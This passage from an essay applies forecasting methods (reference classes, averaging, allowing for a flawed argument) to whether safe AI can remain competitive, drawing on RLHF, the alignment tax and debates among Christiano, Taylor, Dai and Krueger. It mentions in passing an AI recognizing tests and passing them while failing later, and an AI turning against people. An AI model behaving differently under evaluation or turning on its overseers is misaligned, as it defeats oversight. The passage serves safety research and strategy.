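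Companies that sell thousands of products routinely use a version of this rule. A computer forecasts each product's sales, and a planner changes the forecast if they think they have information it leaves out. In *Forecast value added in demand planning*, Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets analysed about 147,000 such forecasts from six studies. The planners' changes typically improved accuracy for only just over half of the products. In a conference summary, Goodwin and Fildes add that lowering a forecast helped more than raising it, and that planners sometimes make changes out of optimism. This is a reason to be suspicious when a specialist raises a low base rate. But any base rate for safe AI is usually a much worse starting point than a computer's sales forecast, so a well-informed adjustment to it has more room to help.

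In *Model combination and adjustment* (2013), Luke Muehlhauser, then the head of MIRI, recommended using several reference classes before making any adjustment. In his example, he is choosing a restaurant in an unfamiliar city, and online reviews, a friend's advice and his own liking for Asian food all favour a Thai one. Then he eats a fruit that makes sour food taste sweet for about an hour, so he no longer expects to enjoy the meal.

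That adjustment is sound because he knows how the fruit works and the reviewers hadn't eaten it. An adjustment is much weaker when it's based on something that past cases also had. For example, a safety team's talent and hard work are a weak reason to adjust, because most of the projects that failed probably had those too.

### Average several forecasts

In 1906 Francis Galton found that the average of 787 guesses at the weight of an ox was very close to the truth. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) reviews more than fifty years of research on averaging and concludes that simple averages are hard to beat. In a large forecasting competition, one equally weighted average came third for yearly data. More sophisticated weights should do better in theory, but they often do worse in practice, partly because forecasters must estimate them from limited data.

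Averaging works because errors in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose n forecasts have no systematic bias, the same error variance σ² (the average squared error), and a correlation of ρ between any two errors. The error variance of their average is

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right).$$

If a hundred specialists have read the same papers and their errors have a correlation of 0.8, averaging their forecasts reduces the variance by only about 20%. Averaging two forecasts whose errors have a correlation of 0.2 reduces it by 40%. So an outsider may learn more by adding one economist who studies competition than by asking another ninety-nine safety researchers.

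But Wang and colleagues also warn that including inaccurate forecasts can make an average worse. The structural argument also doesn't yield a number, so the outsider has to choose one to average with the specialist's 90%. Choosing 20% gives an average of 55%, while choosing 40% gives 65%.

*Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014), by the charity evaluator GiveWell, recommends combining evidence more loosely, by weighing the conclusions of several different perspectives instead of reasoning through a single chain of estimates. A very uncertain perspective can then have only a limited effect on the decision, however extreme its conclusion. One of its examples of a chain is Robin Hanson's case for freezing one's body in the hope of later revival. The case depends on ten propositions, each of which Hanson thought 50–80% likely, so the chance that all ten hold is between 0.1% and 11%. If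 the true probability of one proposition were 1 in 100,000, or if he had overlooked an unlikely condition, that estimate would be far too high.

This is a good argument against relying on a single long chain of reasoning. But the forecasting research supports averaging predictions, whereas GiveWell wants to combine decisions. Someone who averages predictions and then picks the action with the best expected result can still be choosing based on one extreme estimate. GiveWell's limit on how much an uncertain perspective can influence a decision therefore needs a separate defence. GiveWell accepts that a robust enough calculation should determine the decision under either approach.

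### Let the detailed model replace the crude one

If the detailed model is good enough, the base rate is unnecessary, and averaging it in would only make the estimate worse. Similarly, someone who has weighed a suitcase doesn't need to know what suitcases weigh on average.

*Model Combination and Adjustment* gives the example of the speed at which a computer chip carries out instructions one after another. This speed had grown steadily for decades, through several kinds of hardware. But engineers had not reduced energy use as fast as they increased speed, so the physics of heat implied that the trend would falter around 2005. It broke down in 2004. A forecaster who gave the trend and the physics equal weight would have overestimated later speeds.

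A commenter asked whether anyone had really predicted this, and a later reply described a search through the chip industry's planning reports. The industry had identified the main problems, knew of no manufacturable solutions, and had warned that progress might stall in about 2003–2005. But the search found nobody who had predicted that it definitely would, and the reports' speed targets stayed far too high until 2007. Even engineers who understood the mechanism kept relying on the trend, and an outsider could hardly have known that they shouldn't.

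A good fit to existing data isn't enough to justify replacing the cruder forecast. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* points out that two models can pass the same statistical tests and still make very different predictions. For example, one model might predict that the alignment tax stays small, and another that it rises steeply once people can no longer check an AI's work, even though both fit every measurement from today's systems.

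### Allow for a mistaken argument

A specialist's 90% is the chance of success if the specialist's argument is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to include the chance that it isn't. If X is the outcome and A means that the argument is sound, then

$$P(X)=P(X\mid A)\,P(A)+P(X\mid \text{not }A)\,P(\text{not }A).$$

They developed this for scientific reports that give a tiny probability of disaster. One influential analysis of a particle collider took about 30 steps to conclude that the risk of a certain catastrophe was below two in a billion per year. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, far greater than the estimated risk. The collider ran for five years before other researchers noticed a flaw in its safety case, which had treated the Earth's survival as evidence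 of safety even though nobody would have been around to observe its destruction.

Ord and colleagues note that a small chance of error matters mainly when the estimate is extreme. Estimates for safe AI are more moderate, but the chance of error is much larger. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the specialist's model is wrong, and a 20% chance that the method succeeds in that case. The result is

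$$0.7\times0.9+0.3\times0.2=0.69.$$

The table changes one illustrative input at a time.

| Input changed | New value | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 69% |
| Specialist's estimate, from 90% | 80% | 62% |
| | 99% | 75% |
| Chance that the model is wrong, from 30% | 10% | 83% |
| | 50% | 55% |
| Chance of success if it is wrong, from 20% | 5% | 65% |
| | 40% | 75% |

Raising the specialist's estimate to 99% adds only 6 points, while reducing the chance of a wrong model to 10% adds 14. Outsiders should therefore usually ask specialists to test the model before asking for a more precise estimate. A second argument also helps if it is independent of the first. If it also gives 90% and has a 30% chance of being wrong, the chance that both are wrong is 9%, and the result rises to 84%.

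The most common mistake would be to use an ordinary base rate in the last term. Suppose 100 past methods had enthusiastic specialists. Fifty specialists had sound models, and 45 of their methods worked. The other 50 had unsound models, and 10 of their methods worked. The overall success rate is 55%, but the last term should use the second group's 20%. Using 55% would count the sound models twice and raise the answer from 69% to about 80%.

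The formula also treats the model as either right or wrong. A commenter on Muehlhauser's essay describes research in which a standard method of averaging did poorly because it assumed exactly one model was correct. Allowing for mixtures of models worked better. A safety method could likewise work for writing software and fail for running a company, in which case neither 90% nor 20% would describe it well.

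*Epistemic modesty* (2017) raises a deeper problem. If people should discount their beliefs because their reasoning may be wrong, they should discount the resulting beliefs for the same reason, and so on until they believe hardly anything. In the example, repeating the 30% discount lowers the forecast from 69% to 54%, then 44%, and eventually to 20%. An outsider can avoid this by including every known reason for error in the 30% and applying it once. Ord and colleagues apply their method to their own paper and find that much of its effect would remain even if it had a 90% chance of being wrong. In their main example, the method raises a reported risk of one in a billion to one in a million, and allowing for that chance of error lowers the result to about one in ten million.

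So far the specialist's 90% has covered the whole plan. If it instead applies separately to each of five independent steps, the chance that they all succeed is 0.9⁵, or 59%, and the combined forecast falls from 69% to 47%. An overlooked sixth step with an even chance of failure would reduce the 59% to 30%. Successful tests can raise the estimate again. Once three of the five steps have succeeded, the chance of completing the other two is 81%. The chance of overall success is also higher if the steps tend to succeed or fail together, because one favorable circumstance can help several of them.

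### When should one side outweigh the other?

Each of the following conditions changes some part of the calculation.

| Condition | Effect | Side that gains weight |
|---|---|---|
| The structural argument's premises hold in this case | Success is less likely if the specialist is wrong | General argument |
| The plan has many untested steps | The specialist's own estimate should be lower | General argument |
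| Feedback is slow or unclear | The specialist's model is more likely to be wrong | General argument |
| Optimists chose to enter the field | The specialist's optimism is weaker evidence | General argument |
| Someone has measured the cost at the relevant scale | The specialist's model is less likely to be wrong | Detailed case |
| Someone has shown that the constraint doesn't bind | The predicted disadvantage disappears | Detailed case |

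An outsider shouldn't just count how many conditions favour each side. One good measurement of the cost can outweigh slow feedback and self-selection together, because those only affect how far to trust a specialist's judgement, and a measurement reduces the need for that judgement. The selection calculation given earlier shows how little evidence one optimist's opinion may provide, but it doesn't apply to a measured cost such as a bill for computing power.

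The general argument should carry more weight if, for example, a company's safe AI costs 10% more, customers can switch suppliers within a day, no safety law applies to its rivals and the company has no profits to spare. A specialist's confidence that the company will keep its customers shouldn't count for much without evidence that one of these facts is wrong. By contrast, Anthropic's newer classifiers add about 1% to the cost of running a model, and the theorem about constrained optimization is no further help in judging whether that safeguard is affordable today.

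"The relevant scale" includes the system's abilities as well as the project's size. A measurement on a model whose answers people can check may not apply to one whose answers they can't. Similarly, showing that a safety constraint doesn't bind requires showing that one of the best designs for the job is already safe in the sense that matters.

### A case where the conditions conflict

RLHF, or training on human preferences, meets some of the conditions for relying on each kind of evidence. Leading developers have used it in commercial products at full scale, so the detailed case should carry great weight for this kind of safety. But even *The case for a negative alignment tax*, which praises RLHF for improving both safety and performance, concedes that it "probably won't scale". Extending it to systems beyond human ability would require untested steps, and developers would get poor feedback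 about whether those steps had worked.

The conflict is easier to handle if we consider each kind of system separately. For next year's chatbot, an outsider might put the chance that the optimistic model is wrong at 5%. With the other figures unchanged, the chance that safety remains competitive is about 87%. For an AI whose work people can't check, a 60% chance of error might be more reasonable, which lowers the chance that safety remains competitive to 48%. These figures are also illustrations, but they show how someone can accept the measured success of RLHF without being as optimistic about its successors.

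RLHF rewards what people can recognize as good, so its record of success should count for less as models approach the limit of what people can judge, even if nothing has gone wrong yet. A specialist might object that progress is gradual, so each new model will be only slightly harder to oversee than the last, and a long run of successes would be a good guide to the next model. But a long run of successes in computer chips ended when a known physical limit took effect. If developers find a reliable way to check work that people can't judge alone, RLHF's record becomes relevant again.

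### What evidence would change the balance?

A result helps settle the dispute only if one side expected it more than the other. Christiano's approach could produce such a result. For a given line of AI research, he wanted to find either a general way to turn its products into safe, competitive AI or a convincing reason why nobody can.

Taylor's example of a fundamental obstruction comes from the theory of learning. Mathematicians can often guarantee that a program will perform well on the same kind of data it was trained on. No such guarantee is possible when the new data are clearly different, because the training data can't show which of the program's possible rules will still work. Christiano's example of a possible obstruction was an AI that learns how people judge translations and then searches for the translation they would rate highest. He thought it might be impossible to build a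 safe system that performs as well, which would defeat his most ambitious goal. But he had found ways around other apparent obstructions.

Taylor also described what failure might look like without a proof. In this scenario, within ten years researchers have tried to make safe versions of many AI methods, but each safe version was weaker because it lacked something that made the original powerful. When they safely added what was missing, they found that it lacked another source of power. They also have good reasons to think that this would never end.

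She wrote this in 2017, so the ten years are almost over, and the record doesn't clearly match her description. Contrary to it, researchers have reduced many of the measured losses from safety training. But models are getting better at reasoning without writing anything down, and developers may have to give up that source of power if they want to read a model's reasoning. To confirm the pattern she described, researchers would need to show that no other safeguard can replace reading a model's reasoning without a large loss of capability, and that similar losses will keep appearing.

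Krueger doubted that anyone could recognize success or failure, since nobody had defined a safe version of an algorithm. He feared that people might discover a failure only when an AI turned against them. Taylor answered that if researchers remained unable to define one, that would itself be a visible failure, and that they could test their ideas in simple artificial environments first. Such tests would detect confused ideas, but a method can pass them and still fail on a system clever enough to recognize the test.

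Dai objected that any proof of impossibility would cover only a tiny part of the space of possible designs, so developers would assume that a safe design existed elsewhere. Christiano thought it would be enough to show that a particular research programme was dangerous, because its researchers might then switch to another or accept that they needed outside safeguards.

Which of them is right depends on where the promising designs are. Suppose an outsider gives a 69% chance that developers can find a competitive safe design. If an obstruction rules out a set of designs that had a 5% chance of including it, assuming it exists, the estimate falls only to 68%. If the obstruction instead rules out the methods developers actually use, and those had a 50% chance of including it on the same assumption, the estimate falls to 53%. A result about a tiny fraction of all possible designs can therefore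 matter a lot if it covers the ones people are likely to build.

### Acting before the answer is known

Governments and companies have to make plans before such evidence arrives, and the two possible errors aren't equally harmful. Suppose the world would lose 100 units of value if safe AI couldn't compete and nobody had prepared. Preparing an international agreement would use up 5 units and prevent half of that loss. Halting AI development for years would sacrifice 40 units and prevent 80% of it. Compared with doing nothing, preparation is worthwhile if the chance that safe AI can't compete is above 10%, and a halt only if it is above 50%.

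With these invented costs, an outsider should prepare an agreement but not support a halt, whether they accept the 69%, 55% or 41% forecast. At 41%, a halt is better than doing nothing but still worse than preparation alone. A halt would be the best of the three only if the chance of failure exceeded about 117%, which is impossible. The choice of forecasting rule therefore matters less here than it first appeared to, although different costs could change that.

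*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends the principle that people should take a warning more seriously when the possible harm is greater. It compares warnings about AI with engineers' warnings before the space shuttle *Challenger* was destroyed in 1986. Like people who warn about AI, the engineers had no large statistical trials to cite, but NASA still had to decide whether to launch. When doing nothing is also a choice, people have to use rough probabilities.

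An obvious objection is that anyone could then block any project by imagining a big enough disaster. *Big Bang, Low Bar* replies that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. That answers the objection only if those probabilities are well supported. A large possible loss lowers the probability at which precautions become worthwhile, but it isn't evidence that the loss will happen. Precautions can also cause large losses, for example by delaying medical research.

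Because Dai doubted that either Christiano's or MIRI's research would succeed, he wanted people to look for other approaches that could work under different conditions. Suppose two approaches both depend on the same discovery, which has a 30% chance of happening, and both will work if it does. Pursuing both gives the same 30% chance of success as pursuing one. Adding a third approach that doesn't need the discovery and has an independent 20% chance of working raises the chance that at least one succeeds to 44%.

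Christiano argued that the need for coordination would not greatly reduce the value of technical research. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the world learns to coordinate before advanced AI arrives, and that without coordination only a technical solution can prevent disaster. A solution then raises the chance of survival by 80 percentage points. If another dangerous technology follows, the solution helps only if the world learns to coordinate in the meantime. Christiano put the chance of that at one half or more, so the benefit would be at least 40 points. Dai thought this estimate was much too high. If the chance were 10%, the benefit would be only 8 points, and the technical solution would be worth little without work on coordination.
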